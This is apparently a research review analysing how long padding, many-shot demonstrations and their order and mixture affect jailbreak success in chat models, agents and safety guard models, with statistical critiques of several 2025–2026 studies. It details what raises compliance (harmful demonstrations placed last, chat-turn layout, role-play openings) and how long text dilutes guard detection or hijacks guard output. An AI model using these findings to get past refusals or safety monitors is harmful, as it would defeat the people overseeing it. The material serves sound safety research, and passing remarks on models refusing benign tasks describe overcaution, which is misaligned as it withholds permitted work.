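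These changes happened far from the context limit. According to the abstract, models with windows of 1 to 2 million tokens had already lost more than half their performance at 100,000 tokens, 5% to 10% of the window. The large jumps of May 2025, by contrast, came only when the prompt nearly filled the window. So nearness to the limit can't be the only reason length changes behaviour, at least for agents.

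Two features of the set-up could have affected the comparison between models. The team reached Grok and DeepSeek through an outside service and the OpenAI models mostly through OpenAI's own. They could not tell whether a refusal came from the model or from any filter the provider had added. They generated the random padding with an OpenAI tokenizer and adjusted it only for DeepSeek, so Grok may have received more or fewer tokens than the graphs show. Neither problem could easily produce a steady trend with length, unless a provider's filter responded to long prompts.

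### Padding type and position

The agents were sensitive to the type and placement of the padding as well as its length. The simple attention model doesn't predict an effect of placement. In that model, the refusal signal's share of attention depends only on the number of other tokens, which stays the same when the padding moves from one side of the task to the other. A real model also tracks positions, and padding placed after the task puts thousands of tokens between the request and the reply.

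Earlier in the year, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had compared types of padding more cleanly in *LongSafety*. They collected 1,543 pairs of a long document and a risky instruction about it. For 400 of the instructions, they compared the original document with a document on a different safety issue and with randomly chosen words, all of the same length. The two GPT-4o models and the two Llama 3.1 models all gave the fewest safe answers with the original document. Random words and documents on other safety issues had similar effects, so relevance mattered more than whether the text made sense. The choice of text made less difference for the Llama models than for the GPT-4o models.

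*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that related harmless text raised attack success in several models, that unrelated text had much less effect, and that the position of the request mattered.

Relevant text can raise the number of unsafe answers without weakening refusal. A document about a crime gives the model material to summarise or rewrite, so its answer can be more harmful than one written from the instruction alone. Lu and colleagues judged whether answers were safe, so their results do not separate this effect from weaker refusal.

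Their test of length produced different results for the two families of models. For 200 instructions, they cut each document into 100-word paragraphs, ranked the paragraphs by relevance, and built increasingly long contexts by adding paragraphs in order, starting with the most relevant. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then barely changed, which suggests that a little relevant text causes most of the loss of safety. The Llama result is better evidence that length itself matters, since each extension added less relevant text, although the total amount of relevant text was still growing.

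The benchmark's headline comparison exaggerates the effect of adding a document. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers 74.2% of the time without a document and 13.4% of the time with one. But a case with a document counts as safe only if the model answers safely twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. If the document had no effect and the two answers were independent, this rule alone would lower the rate to 0.742², or about 55%. The remaining drop, from about 55% to 13.4%, is still large.

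*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) controlled for length more directly, though it tested instruction-following rather than refusals. Gamage gave agents eight formatting rules, such as a ban on bullet points, and then a long technical task. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools raised the share of runs that broke at least one rule by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 points in Llama 3.3 70B. Slightly longer neutral descriptions reproduced 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama.

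Each condition behind those percentages had about 180 runs, so the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points for Gemini and four for Llama. The Llama increase is less than two standard errors from zero. Gamage's rules were also unrelated to safety training. Still, the result suggests that the effect of long text depends on its content and not just its token count, even when it contains no examples to imitate.

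### A version of signal dilution in which content matters

Signal dilution can accommodate padding that varies in strength. The earlier toy formula gave every token of added text the same attention. If the average padding token instead receives *v* times that amount, the refusal signal's share becomes

share = *mw* / (*mw* + *v*(*L* − *m*))

Related text could have a high *v* because it resembles the request, while random tokens could have a low one. With the same invented values (*m* = 50 and *w* = 20) and a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the share is about 0.50 when *v* is 0.25, 0.20 when *v* is 1, and 0.08 when *v* is 3. This could explain why related text lowers safety more than unrelated text of the same length. But for any positive *v*, the share still falls as the prompt grows, so the revised formula always predicts an effect in the same direction and can't explain the rise in GPT-4.1-nano's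 refusals.

Longer prompts can also impair a model for reasons unrelated to attention shares. In one experiment, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it, which amounts to setting *v* to zero. Performance on ordinary tasks still fell by a similar amount. The only remaining difference from a short prompt was the distance between the question and the information needed to answer it. If distance alone can impair reasoning, it might also impair refusal, so a drop in refusals with longer prompts would not show that attention had become diluted.

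### Less refusal and less ability

A lower refusal rate leads to more harm only if the model can still carry out the tasks it no longer refuses. In the agent experiments, performance on harmless tasks also dropped sharply. Grok's scores on these tasks collapsed in every category between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1-nano's were fairly stable up to 100,000 tokens and then fell. In the team's preliminary runs, performance approached zero soon after 100,000 tokens.

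The two effects combine in a simple way if refused tasks earn no credit:

average harmful score = (1 − refusal rate) × average score on attempted tasks

Grok probably did less harm with long padding, even though it refused less often, because the abstract reports that models with very long windows lost more than half their performance on both benign and harmful tasks. If Grok's refusal rate fell from 80% to 10%, the share of tasks it attempted rose from 20% to 90%, or 4.5 times. For its harmful score to fall by half, its score on attempted tasks must then have fallen by a factor of nine. If the final refusal rate was 40%, the factor is six.

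This calculation is approximate because an agent that refuses partway through a task still earns credit for the steps it has completed. These delayed refusals made up a larger share of all refusals as padding increased, especially in Grok. The refusal rate doesn't reflect this change because it counts an immediate refusal the same as one that comes after several harmful steps.

DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the opposite pattern. Its refusal rate hardly changed, but in several categories its score on harmful tasks rose slightly up to 50,000 tokens and then declined. Weaker refusal can't explain much of that change, and a reader who saw only the scores on harmful tasks might have mistaken the rise for a safety failure.

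Refusals can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested whether models could find facts in long documents when instructed not to make anything up. ChatGPT-5-mini tended to decline harmless questions when the relevant facts lay deep in the text. An agent that can't find its task in 200,000 tokens of noise might also decline, and this may explain some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals. AgentHarm's judge doesn't count replies that mention missing information as refusals, but it would count a short "I can't help with that" whatever the cause. In the padding study, the team also measured refusals of benign tasks and noted that models with very aggressive safety mechanisms, such as Grok, may refuse even those.

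The distinction between fewer refusals and more harmful answers still matters for newer models. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared GPT-6-Luna with DrugAgent, a scientific agent built on it, using direct harmful requests. The model alone explicitly refused 46.0% of them and gave harmful answers to 2.7%, while the agent refused 8.7% and gave harmful answers to 1.3%. The experiment did not test padding, but it shows that refusals can fall sharply without any increase in successful attacks.

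Models also still tend to lose more ability as attacks get longer. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and measured the loss of accuracy on five sets of science questions. The loss rose with the number of tokens a jailbreak added. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean that a longer jailbreak always caused a larger loss. On the questions that needed the most reasoning, the correlation was 0.85.

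Zhu and colleagues used token count as a stand-in for complexity, and longer jailbreaks are usually more complicated, so their result does not isolate the effect of length. Stronger models also lost much less accuracy. The average loss was 33.1% of baseline accuracy in Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% in Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning effort. Experiments that add text to a prompt therefore still need to measure ability separately from refusals. But in the strongest models, a fall in refusals is more likely to mean a real increase in risk, because these models keep more of their ability to carry out the request.

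### One predicted direction, several observed ones

*Constitutional adapters* (2026), which uses padding to test defences, cites the agent experiments and those of Kim and colleagues as evidence that long benign context weakens safety on its own. In the agent experiments, Grok's refusal rate fell as context grew, but GPT-4.1-nano's rose and the other two models' rates changed little, so these experiments do not support the claim as a general rule.

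GPT-4.1-nano refused only 5% of requests without padding, so signal dilution had almost no room to lower its rate. Grok's rate had the most room to fall. If very long padding makes an agent's replies less dependent on the request, low refusal rates should rise and high ones should fall. The two models whose rates changed fit this prediction. GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose, Grok's fell, and both ended near 40% if Grok's rate halved. DeepSeek, whose performance held up best, kept a steady refusal rate. This pattern looks more like a general loss of control over the task than a specific weakening of refusal, although four models are too few to establish it.

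Signal dilution might still lower refusals in GPT-4.1-nano while confusion raises them by more, since the refusal rate shows only the net effect. But the hypothesis predicts little if an unmeasured opposing effect can explain away any model that contradicts it. To test it, researchers would need models that refuse about half of harmful requests without padding, and context lengths at which those models still do harmless tasks well. In the agent experiments, lengths below 50,000 tokens come closest to meeting the second condition, but the large changes in refusals mostly occurred at longer lengths.

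## June 2026: benign and harmful demonstrations mixed in known proportions

The padding experiments used no demonstrations. Dai and Patel of Capital One included them and controlled how many were harmful and how many were benign. In three of their four models, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful demonstrations. Adding benign demonstrations always made the prompt longer, but it lowered compliance in two models, had no detectable effect in a third and raised compliance slightly in the fourth.

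### The experiment

The four models have open weights: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-4-31B from Google, GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, and OLMo-3.1-32B from the Allen Institute for AI. The 1,404 harmful test questions came from three public collections: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, and the test set of the WildGuard classifier. The researchers asked each question twice, with a different random draw of demonstrations each time, which gave 2,808 answers per condition. The standard error of a rate near 50% is therefore about one percentage point, compared with about seven for the 50 questions that Kim and colleagues used.

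The harmful demonstrations started from 1,492 requests in RedTeam-2K, a public collection. Most of the benign ones used ordinary requests from the UltraChat dataset. A version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed wrote the answers to both kinds. The two kinds should therefore differ little in writing style, unlike the benign and harmful demonstrations in the 2025 study, which came from different public datasets.

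Each prompt contained up to 128 demonstrations, entered as earlier turns of the conversation. The researchers don't mention adding any instruction to drop restrictions. They cut every demonstration to 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens of English, so prompts had at most about 64,000 tokens. Except when testing the effect of order, they put the benign demonstrations first and the harmful ones just before the real question. WildGuard then classified each answer as a refusal or not.

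### Three hypotheses about what counts

Let *P* be the probability that the model complies after *N_b* benign and *N_h* harmful demonstrations. Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses about what *P* depends on:

Total count: *P* = *f*(*N_b* + *N_h*)

Harmful count: *P* = *f*(*N_h*)

Joint count: *P* = *f*(*N_b*, *N_h*)

Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns that the assistant always answers, and a benign demonstration teaches this as well as a harmful one does. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, benign demonstrations are uninformative because the model already expects an assistant to answer harmless requests. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds can affect compliance by different amounts. Benign demonstrations could then raise compliance (amplification) or lower it (the offsetting effect).

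The total-count hypothesis also covers the simplest explanation based on length. If all demonstrations are about the same size, the total count is proportional to the number of tokens, so a model that responded only to context length would comply at the same rate for every mixture with the same total. Changing the mixture but not the total is therefore close to a length-matched control.

### The same total with a different mixture

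The researchers used totals of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 demonstrations. For each total they tried five mixtures, in which the harmful fraction was 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, and applied a chi-squared test to the results:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum runs over the counts of compliant and refusing answers in the five mixtures. The expected counts are what would occur if all five had the same compliance rate. A large χ² means the rates differ by more than chance would easily produce. Because they ran six tests per model, they required a p-value below 0.05/6, or 0.0083.

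Llama, Gemma and OLMo passed this threshold at every total, so the researchers rejected the total-count hypothesis for all three. Llama complied with 33.8% of the harmful questions when given no demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations, the rate was about 23% when 16 were harmful, 41% when 32 were, and 51% when 48 were. The three prompts were of similar length, so length can't explain much of this 28-point range.

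The first of those figures is the most surprising. Llama complied 10.5 points less often when 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations preceded the question than when it was given the question alone. Signal dilution predicts more compliance, since the prompt with demonstrations was thousands of tokens longer.

The evidence from GPT-OSS-20B is much weaker. Its p-value passed the threshold at totals of 8, 32, 64 and 128 but not at 4 or 16, and its compliance rate stayed low throughout. With 2,808 answers per mixture, the test can detect very small differences. For example, a steady rise from 8.5% to 11.5% across the five mixtures would give a χ² of about 17.6 and a p-value of about 0.0015. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish benign from harmful demonstrations, but the difference for GPT-OSS-20B has little practical importance and may not be due to harmfulness.

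### Controls for topic, style and length

UltraChat requests differ from harmful ones in subject and phrasing as well as in harmfulness. The researchers therefore repeated the fixed-total test with two other sources of benign demonstrations. One was OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound unsafe. For the other, they had a model rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so that a request for instructions on how to build a bomb became one on how to build a PC. They also cut the demonstrations in this second set to 1,500 characters to match the lengths of the harmful ones more closely.

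Llama and Gemma still passed the threshold at every total with both sources. OLMo missed it only with OR-Bench questions at a total of four. With the rewrites, these three models' p-values were mostly smaller than with UltraChat. If differences in length or phrasing had caused the original result, matching them should have weakened it.

For GPT-OSS-20B, matching did remove the effect, which was not significant at any total with the rewrites. At 128 demonstrations, the p-value was 0.23 with the rewrites and 7 × 10⁻³⁴ with UltraChat. So the model's apparent sensitivity to harmful content at that total may have been sensitivity to style or length.

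OLMo also behaved differently at 128 demonstrations, where its compliance varied much less across the five mixtures with UltraChat (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹) than with the rewrites (p = 10⁻¹⁵⁸). This may be because UltraChat demonstrations tend to be longer than harmful ones, which would make the mostly benign prompts the longest. If length raised compliance a little, it would narrow the gap between mixtures in OLMo and could create one in GPT-OSS-20B. This is speculative because the style of the demonstrations changed too, but a length effect would be most likely to appear in the longest prompts.

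### Adding benign demonstrations to harmful ones

After rejecting the total-count hypothesis, the researchers tested whether benign demonstrations matter at all. They held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of benign ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

logit *P* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ log(*N_h* + 1) + *β*₂ log(*N_b* + 1)

The logit of *P* is the logarithm of the odds of complying, *P*/(1 − *P*). *β*₂ should be zero if only harmful demonstrations matter, negative if benign demonstrations offset the harmful ones, and positive if they add to their effect.

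The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but natural logarithms fit the reported statistics. For Gemma, the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.007, whereas base 10 could not give one below about 0.009 with roughly 42,000 answers and no more than 128 benign demonstrations.

With natural logarithms, adding *N_b* benign demonstrations multiplies the odds of complying by (*N_b* + 1) to the power *β*₂. For Gemma and 31 benign demonstrations,

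32^(−0.2010) = e^(−0.2010 × 3.466) ≈ 0.50

If Gemma would otherwise comply half the time, its odds of complying are 1 to 1. The 31 benign demonstrations reduce them to about 0.5 to 1, or a compliance rate of 33%. The table gives the same calculation for all four models.

| Model | *β*₂ | p-value | Effect of 31 benign demonstrations on the odds | A 50% rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.2010 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷⁵ | × 0.50 | 33% |
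| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1782 | 7 × 10⁻¹²³ | × 0.54 | 35% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.0118 | 0.11 | × 0.96 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.0319 | 0.011 | × 1.12 | 53% |

GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rate rarely reaches 50%. With no demonstrations the rate is 10.3%, and the same increase in the odds would raise it to only 11.4%.

Adding 31 benign demonstrations to 8 harmful ones makes a prompt almost five times as long, if all demonstrations are the same size. In the toy model of attention, going from 4,000 to 19,500 tokens would cut the refusal signal's share by about three-quarters. Yet compliance fell in Gemma and Llama and stayed flat in OLMo. OLMo's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.026 to +0.003, so 31 benign demonstrations changed its odds of complying by somewhere between a 9% fall and a 1% rise. A length effect could still exist in OLMo if the content of the benign demonstrations cancelled it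 almost exactly, but that is unlikely.

Length could also lower compliance, a possibility the simple signal dilution hypothesis leaves out. If added text weakens the refusal signal, it should also weaken the influence of the harmful demonstrations. That might explain part of the offsetting effect, but it could only return compliance to its level with no demonstrations. Llama's compliance rate fell well below that level, so its benign demonstrations must have done more than dilute the harmful ones. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary exchanges, even ones unrelated to safety, reinforce the model's representation of itself as a helpful and harmless assistant.

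In the Bayesian account, this means each benign demonstration multiplies the odds by a number below 1. But the regression uses a logarithm rather than a constant multiplier, so each additional benign demonstration has less effect. For Gemma, the first reduces the odds by 13%, and going from 31 to 63 reduces them by another 13%. A constant multiplier that matched the regression at 31 demonstrations would reduce the odds to about 6% of their starting value at 127, compared with 38% in the fitted regression. The researchers don't report which fits the data better. They also give no values for *β*₁, so the regression doesn't show how many benign demonstrations cancel one harmful one.

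The rewrites and the OR-Bench questions appear only in the fixed-total tests, and the reported values of *β*₂ come from UltraChat alone. Other benign demonstrations might therefore not offset harmful ones by the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support. They tested seven models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. Adding four benign text demonstrations to four harmful ones doubled the number of demonstrations but lowered the success rate in all seven models, by between 0.6 points (GPT-5.4) and 8.0 points (Kimi-VL). With two harmful and six benign demonstrations, the success rate in four of the seven models was slightly lower than with no demonstrations.

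However, Zhang and colleagues use refusals as their example of evidence for the safe mode. If some of their benign demonstrations were refusals rather than helpful answers, a fall in jailbreak success would be much less surprising. Their prompts also contained at most twelve demonstrations, so the results provide little evidence about long contexts.

### The order of the demonstrations

None of the three hypotheses includes the order of the demonstrations, which also affected compliance. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations in five ways. Compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, next to the real question. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or were in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful ones last rather than first raised compliance by 35 percentage points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama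 and about 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS-20B, no two arrangements differed by more than two points.

The prompts had the same number of demonstrations of each kind and about the same length, so neither count nor length explains these differences. The simple Bayesian formula doesn't explain them either, because a sum of evidence is the same in any order. Models seem to give more weight to recent demonstrations. Harmful demonstrations at the start worked about as poorly as those in the middle, which suggests that the demonstrations just before the question matter most.

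Order had an especially large effect in Gemma when only 16 of the 64 demonstrations were harmful. Gemma complied 51.1% of the time when those 16 came last and between 22% and 32% of the time in the other arrangements, not far above its 22.4% rate with no demonstrations. With the same mixture, Llama complied 19.7% of the time when the harmful demonstrations came first, 16.7% when they alternated with benign ones and 15.8% when the order was random, all far below its 33.8% rate with no demonstrations. When 48 of the 64 were harmful, Gemma complied slightly more often when they alternated with benign ones (72.5%) than when they came last (68.3%), probably because many of them were near the end either way.

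Zhang and colleagues spread the same demonstrations over several turns of a conversation and found the same trends in Qwen3-VL-8B. They inferred that the amount of evidence matters rather than when it appears. This doesn't contradict the order effects, because the experiment changed how the demonstrations were divided into turns, not whether the harmful ones came before or after the benign ones.

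The benign demonstrations always came first, where demonstrations seem to have the least influence, so the regression's values of *β*₂ for Llama and Gemma probably understate how much benign demonstrations placed later could offset harmful ones. Recency might also explain why 20 refusals placed before 205 harmful demonstrations did so little to protect Claude 2.0 in the 2024 experiments. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a defence that puts a single safe demonstration at the end of the prompt instead.

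### How training changed the effect

The developers of OLMo publish versions of the model from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could measure *β*₂ at each stage. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The second is direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The last is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

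| OLMo-3.1-32B after | *β*₂ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.0919 | 10⁻³⁹ |
| Preference optimisation | −0.0114 | 0.13 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.0118 | 0.11 |

After supervised fine-tuning alone, 31 benign demonstrations multiplied the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 1.37, which would raise a 50% compliance rate to 58%. This increase would be expected if the model learns in context that the assistant always answers. After preference optimisation, the effect was no longer detectable. Reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but left the effect of benign demonstrations about the same.

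The researchers conclude that preference optimisation is the stage that stops general helpfulness from extending to harmful requests. The timing supports this, but they had only one sequence of checkpoints from one model. The preference data may also have contained examples that taught the model to refuse, in which case the change in data might matter more than the change in method. Comparing the two methods with the same safety examples would separate these possibilities.

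The result for the first checkpoint is also the study's clearest sign of a possible length effect, since compliance rose as harmless text made the prompt longer. Without a comparison using filler of equal length, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the examples of helpfulness rather than the added tokens. If length was responsible, preference optimisation removed its effect over this range, so it can't be an unavoidable result of how attention works.

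### Copying a format without complying

In a further experiment, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same words, either the neutral label "Answer:" or a cheerful offer to help. They checked separately whether the model copied this opening and whether it complied. The prompts in the main comparison had 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations.

Llama often copied the demonstrated opening even when it refused. The neutral label appeared in 86.9% of its refusals and the offer to help in 51.5%. Gemma used the offer in 52.1% of its compliant answers but in 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo behaved more like Llama but copied less often. GPT-OSS-20B usually gave a standard refusal and ignored the demonstrated format.

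Llama's results help explain its low compliance rate with mostly benign demonstrations. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, it still copied the neutral label around 90% of the time, so the long prompt had not stopped it from using the examples. Yet it complied less often than with no demonstrations. The results also count against the idea that a question-and-answer layout is enough to produce compliance, since Llama had picked up the layout and still refused.

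The offer to help also raised the compliance rate by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. The researchers suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted the way Gemma normally begins a compliant answer. The phrase added only a few tokens to each demonstration, so length is unlikely to explain changes this large, especially in opposite directions.

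### Why the 2025 study found the opposite

The results conflict most clearly with those of Kim and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in both studies. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that benign demonstrations worked at least as well as harmful ones on that model at every context length, but in the 2026 study its compliance rose with the fraction of harmful demonstrations. The table lists the main differences between the two experiments.

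| | Kim and colleagues | Dai and Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Opening instruction in the benign tests | Role-play without restrictions | None described |
| Layout | One block of text with written role labels | Earlier turns of a chat |
| Test questions | 50, chosen because models refused them | 1,404 from public collections |
| Llama-3.1-8B with no demonstrations | About 2% | 33.8% |
| Longest prompt | About 128,000 tokens | At most about 64,000 tokens |
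| Order of a mixed set | Random | Harmful last, except in the order tests |
| Judge | GPT-4o | WildGuard |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.7 |

Length range is the easiest difference to rule out as an explanation. Benign demonstrations had an advantage in Llama-3.1-8B with 1 to 64 demonstrations, well within the range that Dai and Patel covered. The jump near the context limit in Llama-3.1-70B can't be compared with their results, because they tested neither that model nor prompts of that length.

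Benign demonstrations most likely did so well in 2025 because they always followed the opening role-play instruction. That instruction may have made an ordinary helpful exchange look as if the assistant had accepted the role. Without it, the same exchange would show only an assistant behaving normally.

But the instruction can't explain why Kim and colleagues' results with harmful demonstrations conflict with Dai and Patel's. With the neutral instruction, Llama-3.1-8B scored zero at every number of harmful demonstrations that Kim and colleagues tried. Dai and Patel described no jailbreak instruction either, yet they found that harmful demonstrations raised the same model's compliance.

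Layout could be responsible, because earlier turns in a chat present the harmful answers as the model's own, while a single block of text makes them part of what the user has written. The model may treat harmful answers in the user's text as a sign of an attack. The results with invented role labels in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* also suggest this, unless the model misread the labels. Layout may matter less in other models. Zhang and colleagues found that eight harmful text demonstrations succeeded 53.1% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B in a single turn and 47.1% when spread over several.

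The choice of questions explains much of the gap between the starting rates of 2% and 33.8%, because the public collections contain many questions that some models answer without an attack. For example, *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the model, refused only 25% of harmful SORRY-Bench requests without any jailbreak attempt.

A low starting rate also makes any offsetting effect hard to detect. The mixture of 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations multiplied Llama's odds of complying by about 0.6. The same multiplier would lower a starting compliance rate of 2% to about 1.2%, a difference of less than half a question out of the 50 in the 2025 test.

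Benign demonstrations might also have opposite effects on different questions, raising compliance on those that Llama normally refuses and lowering it on borderline ones that it normally answers. Suppose Llama always refuses 66% of the questions and always answers the rest. If benign demonstrations raised its compliance on the first group from zero to 20%, its compliance on the second would have to fall from 100% to about 61% to keep the overall rate unchanged. That would be a large shift, but the published averages don't rule it out.

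The judges are a less likely explanation for the reversal, because GPT-4o and WildGuard both, in effect, classified answers by whether the model had refused. Judges can still disagree widely. When people checked a sample of a small Qwen model's answers for *Escaping Alignment* (2026), an estimated 14% of those that one judge had flagged as harmful really were, compared with 79% for another judge. A lenient judge could help explain the higher starting rate in 2026, but it could reverse the ranking of benign and harmful demonstrations only if it made different mistakes after each kind.

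The best way to resolve the conflict would be to run both set-ups on Llama-3.1-8B with the same questions. The experiment would compare the role-play instruction with no instruction, and real chat turns with a single block of text. Each combination would need four versions: one with benign demonstrations, one with harmful demonstrations, one with filler of the same length, and one with nothing before the question. Asking all 1,404 questions once in each of the 16 conditions would produce about 22,500 answers, roughly half as many as Dai and Patel used for each regression.

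If the instruction caused the 2025 result, benign demonstrations would beat harmful ones only when the role-play instruction came first. If the layout caused it, the ranking would differ between the chat and the block of text. To test the effect of question choice, the researchers could sort the questions by how often Llama refuses them in a separate set of runs, then compare the results for each group. The filler would show whether the benign demonstrations lower compliance because of their content or whether any text of that length would.

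## 2026: share of the context against total length in guard models and defences

Adding harmless text to a prompt makes it longer and makes the harmful part a smaller share of the whole. Adding demonstrations to a many-shot attack also makes the prompt longer, but the harmful share stays close to 100% because nearly all of the prompt is harmful. Only the real question's share shrinks. If each demonstration is 250 tokens long, a 50-token question is about 1.2% of the prompt after 16 demonstrations and less than 0.1% after 256.

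In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published an experiment on guard models that separates the effect of share of the context from that of total length. Two studies of defences, from May and September, give less direct evidence about chat models.

### Splitting the loss into share and length

Chen and colleagues took harmful passages from public safety benchmarks and tested whether guard models would label them unsafe. They count 15 guards, but two are second settings of the same model, so there are 13 different models. In one condition, they placed a single harmful passage inside harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words, so the harmful share fell as the text grew. In the other, they filled the text with copies of the passage, which kept the share at 100%.

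| Condition | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage in harmless text | 76.04% | 25.10% | 50.94 points |
| The passage repeated throughout | 85.41% | 67.50% | 17.91 points |

(These averages match the 13 models with the two adjustable ones in their strict settings.)

A falling share can't explain the loss in the second row, so the researchers attribute it to length. They attribute the rest of the loss in the first row to share:

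50.94 − 17.91 = 33.03 points

By this calculation, share of the context accounts for about 65% of the loss and total length for about 35%, so the paper's abstract goes too far in attributing the failure to share "rather than to absolute length".

The split also depends on the scale. Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing falls that start at different levels, and log-odds are often better. In log-odds, the average drops by 2.25 in the first condition and 1.04 in the second, so length accounts for about 46% of the loss.

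Repetition may hide some of the effect of length. A 100-word passage appears about 328 times in a text of 32,768 words, and a guard needs to detect it only once. If the extra copies make detection easier, the effect of length alone is larger than 17.91 points. But some guards may fail because hundreds of identical copies are a strange input. Filling the text with varied harmful passages would avoid that problem, and a many-shot prompt does roughly that.

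### Guard models on many-shot prompts

Chen and colleagues ran six of the guards on 320 many-shot prompts. Average detection fell from 93.3% in the shortest group of prompts to 39.4% in the longest, whose prompts were about 16 times as long. The harmful share could hardly have changed, because the prompts consisted almost entirely of harmful exchanges. Detection still fell by 54 points, about as much as it did in harmless text. So the paper's main conclusion, that detection falls mainly because the harmful share falls, doesn't seem to apply to many-shot attacks.

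The average hides large differences between the guards. Qwen3Guard flagged all 320 prompts and PolyGuard missed only one, so the other four must have flagged only about a tenth of the longest prompts on average. Three of those four flagged between 75% and 81% of all prompts, which suggests they worked well up to some length and then failed almost completely.

The fourth, YuFeng-XGuard, failed differently. It flagged only 10.62% of the prompts, and 88.1% of its outputs were not valid verdicts. Chen and colleagues say the demonstrations had "hijacked" its output. If so, in-context learning disabled the guard by changing what it wrote, rather than by making it classify the prompts as safe.

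The researchers also tried splitting each text into short pieces and flagging the whole text if the guard flagged any piece. This raised average detection of the many-shot prompts from 73.59% to 100%. Splitting a prompt shortens the text the guard checks at one time without making it more harmful, so the result is consistent with an effect of length. But the rule also gives a guard many chances to flag a text. When the researchers split harmless texts of 32,768 words into 64-word pieces, the guards flagged 75.45% of the texts.

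### Differences between guards

The next table shows how often seven of the guards detected a harmful passage in harmless text. Chen and colleagues counted unparseable outputs as wrong answers, and the last column gives the share of these outputs at the longest length.

| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Unparseable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.73% | 81.27% | 68.91% | 6.50% |
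| PolyGuard-7B | 91.86% | 86.95% | 50.32% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.86% | 79.95% | 33.45% | 0.00% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.41% | 17.09% | 25.09% | 7.45% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.14% | 25.86% | 14.50% | 0.00% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.36% | 13.73% | 0.09% | 39.71% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.45% | 6.73% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard started within three points of each other and ended 69 points apart. A loss that varies this much between guards can't be a fixed consequence of how attention works. WildGuard's unparseable outputs explain part of its drop, but it must also have labelled most of the harmful texts as safe. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the most robust guard, is a version of GPT-OSS-20B, the chat model whose compliance changed least in Dai and Patel's experiments, though this may be a coincidence.

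The guards did not simply start guessing. According to the paper's table of results, their accuracy on harmless passages rose by 1.30 points on average, so long text mostly pushed their verdicts toward "safe". (The paper's text describes the same 1.30 points as a fall.)

The position of a harmful passage mattered even when share and length stayed the same, although the simple attention formula predicts no such effect. The guards detected harmful passages more easily at the beginning or end of a text than in the middle. For user prompts, this gap grew from 6.67 points at 256 words to 30.88 points at 16,384 words.

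Detection was 1.73 to 4.45 points higher when the harmless Wikipedia text was related to the harmful passage than when it was random. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps guard models sensitive to risk. In the 2025 tests of chat models, however, related text lowered safety more than unrelated text did.

### Measurements inside the guards

For six of the guards, the researchers measured the margin, which is the difference between the model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe" just before it gives its verdict. When harmless text surrounded the harmful passage, the margin and the attention to the passage fell in all six guards as the text grew. When copies of the passage filled the text instead, attention to it rose and most margins stayed stable or increased slightly.

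Across 48 combinations of guard and length, attention and margin had a correlation of 0.65 after the researchers controlled for length. The correlation between margin and detection was 0.83. But they did not control for differences between guards, which could produce some of this correlation even if attention had no effect.

Directly changing the attention gives better evidence. A transformer runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Chen and colleagues picked the 5% of heads that focused most on the harmful passage and multiplied their attention to it by 2, 4 and 8. Detection in texts of 8,192 words or more rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads made almost no difference.

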